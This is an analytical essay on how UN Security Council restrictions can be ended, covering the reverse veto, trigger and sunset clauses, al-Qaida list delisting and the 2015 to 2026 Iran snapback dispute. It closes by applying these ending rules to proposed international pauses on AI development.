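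A trigger that depends on the Secretary-General also lets the permanent members apply pressure, because the Council recommends candidates for the post and any of the five can veto one. In November 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros-Ghali. His handling of the embargo was not the reason, but the vote showed later Secretaries-General that a single permanent member could block their reappointment. A precise standard gives some protection, since it is harder to pressure an official who only has to report whether three governments have signed a treaty.

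### Names on the al-Qaida list

The Council has also set a different default for removing people from its list of those linked to Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Anyone on the list can apply to an Ombudsperson, an independent official appointed by the Secretary-General, who gathers information and recommends whether the sanctions committee should remove the name. Before 2011, one committee member's objection could keep a name on the list. Under Resolution 1989, adopted in 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it.

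The rule has one exception. If the committee does not agree, any member can have the question referred to the full Council, and the sanctions on that person stay in force until the Council decides. A permanent member could then veto the removal, so the reverse veto still exists, but using it means defending the case against one named person at a higher level and probably in public.

This seems to have discouraged members from trying. In the first half of 2024, the United Nations stated that the committee had never overturned a recommendation. By September of that year, the Ombudsperson's office had completed 102 cases, 71 of which ended in removal (United Nations, 2024).

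The permanent members accepted the change under outside pressure. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, because he had been given no fair chance to answer the case against him. European governments had to choose between obeying their courts and obeying the Council. A credible way off the list was better for Washington than having Europe stop applying it. The permanent members also give up much less by removing one name than by lifting an embargo on a country.

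The reform has not spread to the Council's other lists, where people apply for removal through a Focal Point, an office that receives requests but cannot start a removal that takes effect by default. The Council strengthened the Focal Point in 2024, as the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024) reports, but did not give it the Ombudsperson's power. The Ombudsperson's mandate is also temporary. The Council last renewed it in June 2024 for three years, with Russia abstaining. If a permanent member vetoes the next renewal, the Ombudsperson's office will close and the names will stay on the list, much as the North Korean sanctions stayed in force after their panel ended.

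### Whether such clauses are lawful

The most direct legal objection to Caron's clause is that a permanent member cannot waive its veto in advance. Article 27 sets one voting rule for substantive decisions, and the Council cannot amend the Charter by resolution.

Caron's supporters can answer that the Council already decided, with no permanent member objecting, that the measure would last until a certain event. A vote by twelve members is such an event, just as a date is, so it is not a new Council decision under Article 27. Hardly anyone doubts that sunset clauses are lawful, and they can also end a measure that a permanent member wants to keep.

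Galbraith mentions but sets aside an awkward comparison with American constitutional law. Congress used to pass laws giving the president powers that Congress could later cancel without the president's signature. By signing these laws, presidents in effect agreed in advance to give up their veto over the cancellation. The Supreme Court nevertheless struck down the arrangement in 1983, because the Constitution prescribes a single procedure for making law. One could argue that the Charter likewise prescribes a single procedure for making Council decisions.

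But the Charter's veto protects the states that hold it, and they may already abstain without blocking a resolution, despite the words of Article 27. If practice can depart that far from the text, a permanent member can probably also agree in advance that its no vote will not stop a particular measure from ending. No court has ruled on the point, and Galbraith found little scholarship on it apart from Caron's article.

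The legal scholar Danesh Sarooshi raised a different objection in a 1999 book on the Council's powers, arguing that the Council cannot delegate the decision that a threat to peace has ended. As Galbraith quotes him, the permanent members were always meant to be able to veto a finding "that such a situation had ended". On this view, a clause letting the Secretary-General declare peace restored would be unlawful.

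Galbraith replies that ending a measure is a more modest power than starting one, because it can only stop extraordinary action. This is not very persuasive as a general rule, since lifting an embargo on a country close to building a nuclear weapon could do as much damage as any measure the Council has imposed.

Her other reply is better. Even if Sarooshi is right, his rule covers only the finding that a threat has ended, and the Council can end a measure without making that finding. In Resolution 1021, for example, the Council determined in the preamble that the situation in the region "continues to constitute a threat", and in the first paragraph it arranged for the arms embargo to end. Sarooshi also acknowledged that his view was hard to reconcile with Korea, where the American-led UN Command signed the 1953 armistice without asking the Council.

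Galbraith judges a trigger by whether it gives enough protection against arbitrary use. Twelve governments rarely agree on a whim, so they need little guidance in the text. A single state needs a stricter standard, and she doubts that the Council could lawfully hand the power to a private body. The test is sensible, but it is her proposal, not settled law. It also leaves open who decides whether a single state has met the standard, which matters most when the other members think it has not.

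### Why permanent members might agree, and why they mostly have not

Galbraith argues on political grounds that a trigger makes a resolution easier to adopt, because doubtful permanent members need not fear being unable to end it. The trigger also gives its holder influence before it is used, because the states carrying out the resolution have to take the holder's complaints seriously. A sunset clause gives some of the same influence, but only as the renewal date approaches.

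But a trigger that reassures states with doubts about a measure can make its supporters less willing to accept it. If Russia and China together could have ended the 2011 authorization in Libya, they might well have done so by the summer, so Britain, France and the United States would have had little reason to accept the clause. They might have bypassed the Council and looked for another legal basis. A clause requiring twelve votes to end the authorization would have carried much less risk for them, since the five states that abstained would have needed seven of the ten supporters to change sides.

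Galbraith thinks triggers are underused and that the Council should usually require more than one state to activate them. She also argues that even a single-state trigger is typically fairer than the reverse veto, because the state must meet a standard and usually has to wait. The procedure is fairer, but the result isn't always. If thirteen members still support a measure, as they did over Mali, letting one state end it is no fairer than letting one state prolong it.

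The Council is not known to have adopted Caron's clause. Galbraith wrote in 2015 that the Council had almost never used trigger terminations, and the examples she gives rely on the Secretary-General or individual states, not on a larger majority. No later sanctions resolution appears to let a larger majority end the sanctions.

The most likely explanation is that the clause is nobody's first choice. A permanent member that fears being trapped in a measure does better with a sunset clause, which lets it end the measure alone, than with Caron's clause, which would require it to find eleven allies. A permanent member that strongly supports the measure would rather have no ending clause. Caron's clause is a compromise between these positions, so someone has to want a compromise enough to propose it.

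Russia's failed attempt in 2024 to put an end date on the North Korean sanctions was a chance to propose a clause letting twelve votes end them. The clause would have been safe for the United States, because Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were also on the Council and any four of the five could have blocked termination. For the same reason, Russia would have gained almost nothing from it that year, and its later value to Russia would have depended on changes in the Council's membership and opinions.

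Elected members have more to gain, since the clause would give their votes real power over ending a measure. They also have some leverage, because any seven of them can stop a new resolution by withholding their votes. But most measures outlast their two-year terms, so the benefit would go mainly to governments that are not yet on the Council. An elected member that uses its influence to get such a clause gives up something else it could have gained during its own term.

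## The Iran snapback, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 the Security Council deliberately wrote a reverse veto into Resolution 2231, which let one permanent member restore UN sanctions on Iran even if the other fourteen Council members wanted them to stay lifted. France, Germany and Britain started this procedure, called snapback, in August 2025. Most Council members and the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, hold that the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China disagree.

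The Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously on 20 July 2015 to endorse a deal that Iran had reached six days earlier with the five permanent members and Germany. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Council agreed to end the sanctions it had built up in six resolutions between 2006 and 2010. The sanctions ended in January 2016, when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the first agreed steps.

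### How snapback works

Snapback starts when a "participant State", meaning a party to the deal, gives the Council notice of what it considers "significant non-performance" of the deal's terms. Council members then have ten days to submit a draft resolution continuing the sanctions relief, under paragraph 11 (quoted in Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention*). If nobody does, the Council's president must submit one. The Council must vote within thirty days of the notice.

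Under paragraph 12, if the Council does not adopt the draft, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Under paragraph 13, the relief continues without a vote if the state that gave the notice tells the Council within the thirty days that the parties have resolved the issue.

The draft resolution to continue sanctions relief is substantive, so a permanent member can give notice and then veto the only text that would keep the sanctions off. Germany, which has no veto, could start the process but would need other countries to defeat the draft. Sievers and Daws point out that the draft also fails if it gets fewer than nine votes, which gives elected members some influence.

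In effect, a notice puts a thirty-day time limit on relief that would otherwise continue indefinitely. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that the permanent members form their opinions independently, and that each is 80 per cent likely to want the relief to continue. An ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions would almost never avoid a veto, but at least one member would want to snap them back about two times in three.

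Judged by Galbraith's three questions of who may act, on what standard and how soon, the procedure does very little to stop a determined state. The state can act alone, it need only believe that Iran is in serious breach, and it has to wait only thirty days.

### Why the negotiators wanted it

The American and European governments worried that if they lifted the sanctions and Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto a new resolution to restore the sanctions. Snapback removed that risk. When the Council adopted Resolution 2231, the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said that if the United States believed Iran was violating the deal, "we can trigger a process" that would reinstate the sanctions.

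Iran benefited from accepting the snapback, because governments that can easily restore sanctions have less reason to delay lifting them. Iran was free of most UN sanctions within six months of the deal, whereas Iraq had waited through the 1990s for relief that the United States would not grant.

John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected at the time that snapback set a precedent that other states could use to bypass the American veto. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*, reply that any such clause would have to be part of a substantive resolution, so each permanent member could veto it. This answers Bolton's legal point, but a permanent member can consent to a clause and later regret it, which is how the reverse veto arises. By 2025 Russia and China opposed the use of snapback but could not withdraw the consent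 they had given ten years earlier.

The resolution did limit how long that consent would bind them. Under paragraph 8, all its provisions would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The Council would then stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue, and nobody could use snapback any longer.

This expiry meant that Iran would not face the threat of restored sanctions indefinitely, but it also gave the Western governments a reason to act before they lost the power to restore them. Because the procedure takes thirty days, a state had to give notice by about 17 September 2025 to complete it in time.

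### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, and Iran responded by gradually exceeding the deal's limits. On 14 August 2020 the Council rejected an American draft resolution to extend the arms embargo on Iran, which was due to expire that October. Only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in voting for it. Six days later the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, made the first attempt to trigger the snapback by notifying the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments under the deal.

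The dispute was over whether the United States was still a participant in the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Pompeo relied on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants". The resolution contains no provision for removing a country from the list. The other members answered that a state cannot leave an agreement and keep the rights of a party to it. They could also cite Trump's 2018 memorandum, whose title refers to "ceasing" U.S. participation.

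Thirteen of the fifteen members, including Britain and France, refused to treat the United States' letter as a valid notice. They could not have defeated it in a vote, because the United States would have vetoed any draft to continue the sanctions relief, and paragraph 12 would then have restored the sanctions. Indonesia, which held the Council presidency that month, declined to submit a draft, so the Council never voted.

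In September the American government announced that the sanctions were back. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, took no steps to restore the sanctions committee, citing uncertainty about whether the process had started. Almost no government acted on the American claim, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

The American reading of paragraph 10 was arguable, but it failed because hardly anyone accepted it. Resolution 2231 gave no one the power to decide whether a notice was valid, so its validity depended on how other governments and the Secretariat reacted. Russia and China were on the winning side in 2020, but they had much less support when they used the same approach in 2025.

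### The European notice of 2025

France, Germany and Britain had stayed in the deal. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent purity, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent and close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. In June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

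The three governments gave notice on 28 August. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit, and several hundred kilograms of unaccounted-for uranium enriched to 60 per cent. They timed the notice so the process would finish before Russia took over the Council presidency in October. As president, Russia could not have stopped the sanctions from returning under paragraph 12, but it could have cast more doubt on the procedure by refusing to submit a draft, as Indonesia had.

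The Europeans also offered to postpone the October expiry if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran agreed with the IAEA on how inspections might resume. The agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could have checked before the thirty days ended whether Iran was carrying it out. The Europeans did not think the agreement was enough.

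South Korea, which held the presidency in September, submitted the required draft, and the Council voted on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief. Nine members voted against: Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, Britain and the United States. Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Britain's ambassador argued that adopting the draft would have ended the six old resolutions permanently. She was right in practice, because the thirty days required after a new notice, even one given that day, would have ended after the October expiry.

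A week later, on 26 September, the Council voted on a Russian and Chinese draft to extend Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. The draft failed by the same 4 votes to 9, with the same two abstentions. Supporters wanted more time for talks. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Slovenia objected that an extension should set precise conditions for Iran, and Sierra Leone wanted steps with dates.

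The sanctions were due to return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 28 September, the evening of 27 September in New York. According to *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (Amiri, 2025), they included an arms embargo, limits on ballistic missile work, asset freezes and travel bans. The old resolutions also barred Iran from enriching any uranium, whereas the deal had allowed limited enrichment.

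The draft to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short, so no permanent member needed to veto it. The outcome depended on Russia and China being unable to veto the return of sanctions. If the Europeans had proposed new sanctions in an ordinary resolution, Russia and China would have vetoed it. The resolution might not even have won nine votes, because several members that voted no on 19 September, including Sierra Leone and Panama, stressed diplomacy and might not have supported new sanctions.

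### Whether the notice was valid

Iran argued that the three European states had lost their rights as participants by breaking the deal. After the American withdrawal, they had not delivered the trade that the deal promised, and they had kept some national sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023. Russia called them "chronic violators". Iran's argument resembles the one that defeated the American attempt at snapback in 2020, but the United States had formally left the deal, while the European states were still in it. If a disputed breach were enough to end a state's rights, any state facing snapback could block it by accusing the other side of a breach.

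Russia also argued, more persuasively, that France, Germany and Britain had to finish the deal's dispute procedure before going to the Council. Paragraph 36 of the deal sets out this procedure, which can take up to 35 days, and mentions notifying the Council only as the last step. The three countries started the procedure in January 2020, the participants extended its time limit indefinitely, and the Europeans later suspended it.

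Britain replied that a notice from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance is "all that is required". The wording of Resolution 2231 supports this. Paragraph 11 does not require states to use the dispute procedure first, and paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use it. Still, the Council endorsed the whole deal, including paragraph 36, so Russia can reasonably argue that the negotiators expected states to follow the steps in order. A court might have taken that argument seriously, but the Europeans have the stronger case on the text of the resolution alone.

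Since October 2025, Russia and China have mainly argued that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, as paragraph 8 provided, and that the Council therefore has no sanctions on Iran to discuss. Western states reply that the completed snapback kept the resolution in force, a position France and Britain repeated at a 2026 meeting covered in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*.

Paragraph 12 supports that reply, because it cancels paragraph 8, the expiry clause, once the old sanctions return. A valid notice would therefore have stopped Resolution 2231 from expiring in October. The resolution expired on schedule only if the notice was invalid, in which case the old sanctions had never come back. Either way, the expiry doesn't strengthen the Russian and Chinese case, which still depends on their objections to the notice.

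China has also argued that the Council never reached a consensus that snapback had begun. But the procedure was meant to work without one, because requiring Chinese and Russian agreement would have given the Western governments no protection against Chinese and Russian vetoes.

The Secretariat sided with the Europeans this time. It announced that the sanctions had applied again since 27 September and restored the sanctions committee's website and list of names. Russia called the Secretariat's position "erroneous and unlawful". The Secretariat cannot bind member states, but its decision gave banks and customs officials a UN list to work from, which they had lacked in 2020. Russia and China nonetheless judge for themselves whether they are still bound, as Britain did over Rhodesia in 1979.

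### A committee without a chair or experts

Snapback restored the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, but the UN still needed that consent to administer them. The old resolutions came back along with their sanctions committee and panel of experts. The committee works by consensus, so Russia and China could stop it from approving the panel's members. Guterres proposed candidates, but the committee never approved them. Members also could not agree on a chair, which held up appointments to the Council's other committees.

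Russia and China also took the dispute to the full Council. In March 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Russia's representative acknowledged that they had blocked the Council's programme of work for that month to prevent a briefing on the committee. In June, the American representative complained that two members were also blocking the committee's regular ninety-day report.

By then the question had become more urgent, because the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and inspectors had lost track of material and equipment at all of its declared nuclear sites. At the June meeting Liberia, an elected member, proposed that the Secretariat take over reporting, a proposal that the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes as a stop-gap. If the proposal needed a substantive resolution, Russia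 or China could veto it.

On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, three voted against and eight abstained, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). China and Russia voted against. The next day, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the two were resisting an attempt to get the sanctions committee working.

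The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September. On 17 September the United States put forward a draft to extend it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The same four countries had taken the same positions in June, when Russia tried to stop the Council from holding its meeting on Iran. That vote was on the agenda, a procedural matter to which the veto does not apply, so the meeting went ahead.

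| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed for lack of votes |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed for lack of votes |
| June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed, since no veto applied |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the panel of experts | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |

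The panel had never had any members, so the September veto changed less than the headlines suggested. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, explains that the Council had gone a full year without a panel. But before the veto, Russia and China could have allowed one by dropping their objections to its members. Now the Council must also adopt a new resolution.

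The sanctions on Iran stayed in force, as the sanctions on North Korea did when Russia closed the North Korea panel in 2024. The Iran committee also stayed in place, which, unlike the panel, has no fixed term (The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*).

After the vote, the American delegation said it would focus on getting a committee chair appointed and updating the list of sanctioned names, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports. Both steps need the committee's consent, and therefore Russia's and China's. France is looking at other ways to enforce the sanctions. Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea, as one possibility. The Council does not appear to have voted on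 the sanctions again by early December 2026.

American officials think Russia and China want to avoid scrutiny of their own dealings with Iran. A VOA editorial, which carries the American government's views, accuses Russia of buying Iranian ballistic missiles and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. If that is true, Russia broke the restored arms embargo. The embargo was always going to be weak without Russia and China, the major arms exporters most willing to sell to Iran.

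The restored sanctions matter more elsewhere. The European Union reimposed its own measures within days of the snapback, and governments that follow the UN list now have a legal duty to freeze the assets of the people and companies on it. Iran therefore faces UN sanctions in some countries but not in others, and a firm's obligations depend on where it does business. A Council vote settled this kind of uncertainty over Rhodesia within days, but the Council is unlikely to settle it that way here because each side can veto a resolution that adopts the other's view.

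### What it would take to lift the sanctions again

The restored resolutions have no end date. Under their terms, the Council will end the sanctions as soon as it determines that Iran has complied, but that determination is a substantive decision, so any permanent member can veto it. The United States and Britain used similar wording to hold up relief for Iraq. The American representative told the Council in September 2025 that snapback did not rule out "later removal through diplomacy". That is true, but removal would be subject to the same veto. The October 2025 expiry, which would have freed Iran from the old resolutions without a vote, no longer helps it.

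A deal between the United States and Iran would not be enough to end the UN sanctions. In June 2026, the two governments announced a memorandum to end their war and negotiate a nuclear agreement. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, found significant obstacles to a final agreement, including a resurgence of fighting. In the text reproduced in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding*, the United States promised not to impose new sanctions while the talks continued. But France and Britain are not parties to the memorandum, and either could keep the UN sanctions in force even if the United States were satisfied.

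France's ambassador told the Council that members could consider lifting the sanctions only after a robust agreement had been concluded and implemented. France also demanded that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz, stop its missile attacks and cut off armed groups across the region, but it did not make these formal conditions for lifting. In 2003 France delayed the end of the Libya sanctions after Washington and London had settled with Libya, and it could do the same with Iran.

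Russia and China want Iran free of UN sanctions, but proposing a resolution to lift them would imply that the sanctions are in force. The opponents of the Iraq war had the same reason not to propose repealing Resolution 678. If the Western governments were ready to lift the sanctions, careful drafting could probably solve this problem. Resolution 460 on Rhodesia left the legal dispute there open, and a similar text could let both sides keep their positions on whether the Iran sanctions returned in September 2025.

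It would be harder to agree on what happens if Iran breaks a new deal. In 2015 the Western governments agreed to end the sanctions partly because they could restore them without Russian or Chinese consent. After the dispute over the 2025 notice, Russia and China have good reason to refuse another snapback clause, and without one the Western governments have less reason to give up the sanctions. The Council could instead suspend the sanctions for six months or a year at a time, as it once offered Iraq. But any permanent member could then end the relief by vetoing its renewal, and Iran would struggle to attract investors with relief promised for such a short time.

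## Could an international pause on AI development be lifted?

As of December 2026, no international pause on AI development is in force, but several people have proposed one. Any such pause would raise Caron's question of who can end a restriction once it exists. Most of the proposals go into more detail on starting and policing a pause than on ending it. None would have the Security Council order the pause, and none discusses the reverse veto. Any lessons from the Council's record are therefore inferences, and some are weaker because a pause differs from sanctions.

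### What the proposals provide

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. In 2023 the institute had asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, but a signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the new statement was not a call for another temporary pause. The one-sentence statement has no end date and does not specify who would judge whether the scientists agree or the public approves. It also contains no voting rule and gives the Security Council no role.

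Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed text, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many to train its R1 model. States could keep using the models they already had.

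An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others. It would decide by consensus, so either member could block a decision. A technical body under it could raise the limit on training, but either member could veto the change. Ending the ban altogether would take an amendment, which would need only the Executive Council's consent. The other parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

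The draft treaty therefore contains a reverse veto, held at first by two states instead of five. Scher and colleagues intend this, since they present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. Two states are more likely than five to agree to end the ban. If each is independently 90 per cent likely to want it ended, as in the earlier model, two agree 81 per cent of the time and five 59 per cent. Each new member of the Executive Council would add another veto.

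In their explanation of the treaty, they suggest some conditions for lifting the ban: a record over several years of solving problems in alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a development project under global monitoring. They leave the details open. The treaty would last indefinitely, and its articles on amendment and duration set no test for lifting the ban.

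A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The Security Council would have no say in ending the ban, since its only role in the draft is to hear states' appeals for action against violators.

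The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is much more modest. Its signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter imposes no restriction, so it needs no rule for ending one, no withdrawal clause and no role for the Council. But governments that build these tools will also need to decide how a slowdown ends.

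In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes American legislation to slow it down. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A "qualified agency" could lengthen the wait substantially, according to passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The government could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

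Under Amodei's plan, development resumes automatically at the end of each waiting period unless the agency extends the period. Other states do not vote on this, and the Security Council has no role. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but the waiting period does not depend on that coordination.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because companies would continue their research with the previous model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, so they are not independent. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The commitment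 is voluntary, so the company can end it on its own.

In his own proposal, published on 1 December, Lifland calls for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. The United States would therefore end the pause based on its own judgment of China's intentions.

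| Proposal | Who ends the restriction | Vote and standard | Can a state leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | Nobody named | No vote; scientific consensus and public support | Not covered |
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | The United States and China | Both must agree; no fixed test | Yes, with notice and the loss of its chips |
| Amodei's waiting period | It ends by itself unless an American agency extends it | No vote; a set number of days | It binds companies under American law only |
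| Lifland's American pause | The American government | No vote; failed talks and a China set on racing | The United States can resume alone |

Governments are a long way from adopting any of these. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to discuss the risks and benefits of the technology. A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents do not limit what either country may build.

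### One pause under four ending rules

Suppose the Council, acting under Chapter VII, ordered every state to forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China would both have to accept the resolution, since either could veto it. Suppose also that some years later, researchers reported real progress on alignment, and governments disagreed about whether it was enough.

American companies would probably be ahead when the pause began. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They accept that the treaty they propose would give up the American lead. A government in front may want the pause to lapse because its companies are losing income and its lead is worth less each year that rivals spend building chips and training engineers. Those losses may also give a government that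 is behind a reason to keep the pause.

These interests could also be reversed. The leading government might welcome a pause that kept everyone else behind, and a trailing government might want to restart AI development as soon as it had caught up. Negotiators cannot know which interests will apply ten years later, so they should judge a rule for ending the pause without assuming who will be ahead.

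If the resolution had no end date, any of the five permanent members could keep the pause in force. China could do so to gain time. Russia, whose AI companies are far behind, would lose little by doing so and could ask for something unrelated in return for its consent to lifting the pause, such as relief from Western sanctions. France made its consent to ending the Libya sanctions depend on more money for the families of bombing victims. A permanent member could demand much more when two great powers want to restart an industry worth trillions of dollars.

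With yearly renewal, any permanent member could end the pause by vetoing its extension, and seven members could end it by abstaining. A leading state that wanted to restart development would only have to wait for the renewal date. It could also use the renewal vote to bargain. China might offer to renew only if the United States dropped its export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep.

A known expiry date also gives companies a reason to prepare for the end of the pause. They could order chips and plan large training runs for the day after. Each government would see the other's companies doing this and might conclude that the other meant to let the pause lapse. If each renewal had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, a ten-year pause renewed annually would have a 39 per cent chance of surviving its nine renewals. With three-year terms, it would need only three renewals and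 have a 73 per cent chance.

Under Caron's modified voting clause, any twelve of the fifteen members could end the pause, and no state could veto the decision. Russia could not demand concessions in return for its consent, and the United States could not end the pause without eleven others. Any four members could keep the pause in force. This rule handles a lone holdout best, whichever state that is.

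The clause has a drawback for a pause that it doesn't have for sanctions. When the Council lifts an embargo over one member's objection, that member can usually keep its own embargo. If twelve members lifted an AI pause over China's objection, China could keep restraining its own companies, but that would not protect it from what American companies built. A government that sees superintelligence as a threat to its survival may refuse to let twelve others decide when the risk is acceptable. The United States would have the same worry if China were ahead.

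A pause could be designed to end a set time after a technical body reported that researchers had met certain conditions, which would take the decision away from governments. Galbraith notes that Resolution 2231 contained a similar trigger, because the old sanctions on Iran ended once the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had taken specified steps. No state could veto that report. But nobody can yet measure whether a future AI system will be safe as reliably as inspectors can count centrifuges.

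The body would also come under pressure. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council appoints and can dismiss the technical body's director-general, and each Council member can veto the body's decisions. A trigger would need a more independent body. For example, its members might serve a single long term, and its budget might be fixed in advance.

Drafters would have to be careful with any power to overrule the body. The Council ended its arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia on a timetable that would run "unless the Council decides otherwise". If an AI pause used the same wording, a leading state could force a restart once the body had reported. It could veto any resolution to keep the pause, even if the other fourteen members had found a serious mistake in the report.

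| Ending rule | Who could keep the pause going | Who could end it | If the Council adopts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended resolution | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Nine members, with no veto | The pause continues |
| Yearly renewal | Nine members, with no veto | Any permanent member, or any seven members | The pause ends |
| Twelve-vote clause | Any four members | Any twelve members | The pause continues |
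| Technical body's report | The body, by not reporting | The body | The pause continues until the body reports |

Galbraith also describes an arrangement that could make a restart more gradual. In Resolution 943 of 1994, the Council agreed to suspend some sanctions on Yugoslavia for 100 days if two international mediators certified certain facts. The suspension could end within five days if the Secretary-General made contrary findings. A technical body could likewise allow larger training runs for a trial period and stop them after a bad result, but stopping them would not undo the runs already completed. The Council can restore an embargo, but a dangerous model may already have been copied or done its damage before anyone votes.

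### How far the comparison with Iraq holds

The reverse veto would constrain the United States or China much less than it constrained Iraq, which was the target of the sanctions and had no veto. Under a pause, the United States and China would be restraining themselves. Each would have a veto in the Council and could start training again, though other states might respond with sanctions or by cutting off chips, and the other country would probably restart too.

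Keeping sanctions on Iraq did the United States little harm, so it could hold out for years. An American government that blocked the end of an AI pause, by contrast, would be holding back its own companies. Of the five permanent members, Russia is the most likely to hold out with little harm to itself.

Whether the two leading states stay in a pause would depend on what each expects to happen if it leaves. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each side must be confident enough that the other is also constrained. Without that confidence, a legal duty to continue the pause will probably not keep either state in it for long. Between these two states, a collapse seems a bigger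 danger than a pause that nobody can end.

States without a veto would be closer to Iraq's position. Under the draft treaty, India or Brazil would have to wait until Washington and Beijing agreed to end the ban. If they stayed outside the treaty, its members would deny them AI chips, and if they joined and then left, they would have to surrender the chips they had. Scher and colleagues would also let members seize chips or attack facilities, as a last resort, to stop a state from developing superintelligence. That threat would be far more credible against Brazil than against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons.

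The draft would also allow the kind of holds that kept pumps and ambulances out of Iraq. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal, but each would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body could exempt work on medicine or self-driving cars, again subject to a veto. Either government could therefore delay a third country's hospital software without giving much of a reason, and the project would stay blocked by default. The two governments may not use the power this way, but the sanctions committee's record suggests that it would be sensible to add a deadline for objections.

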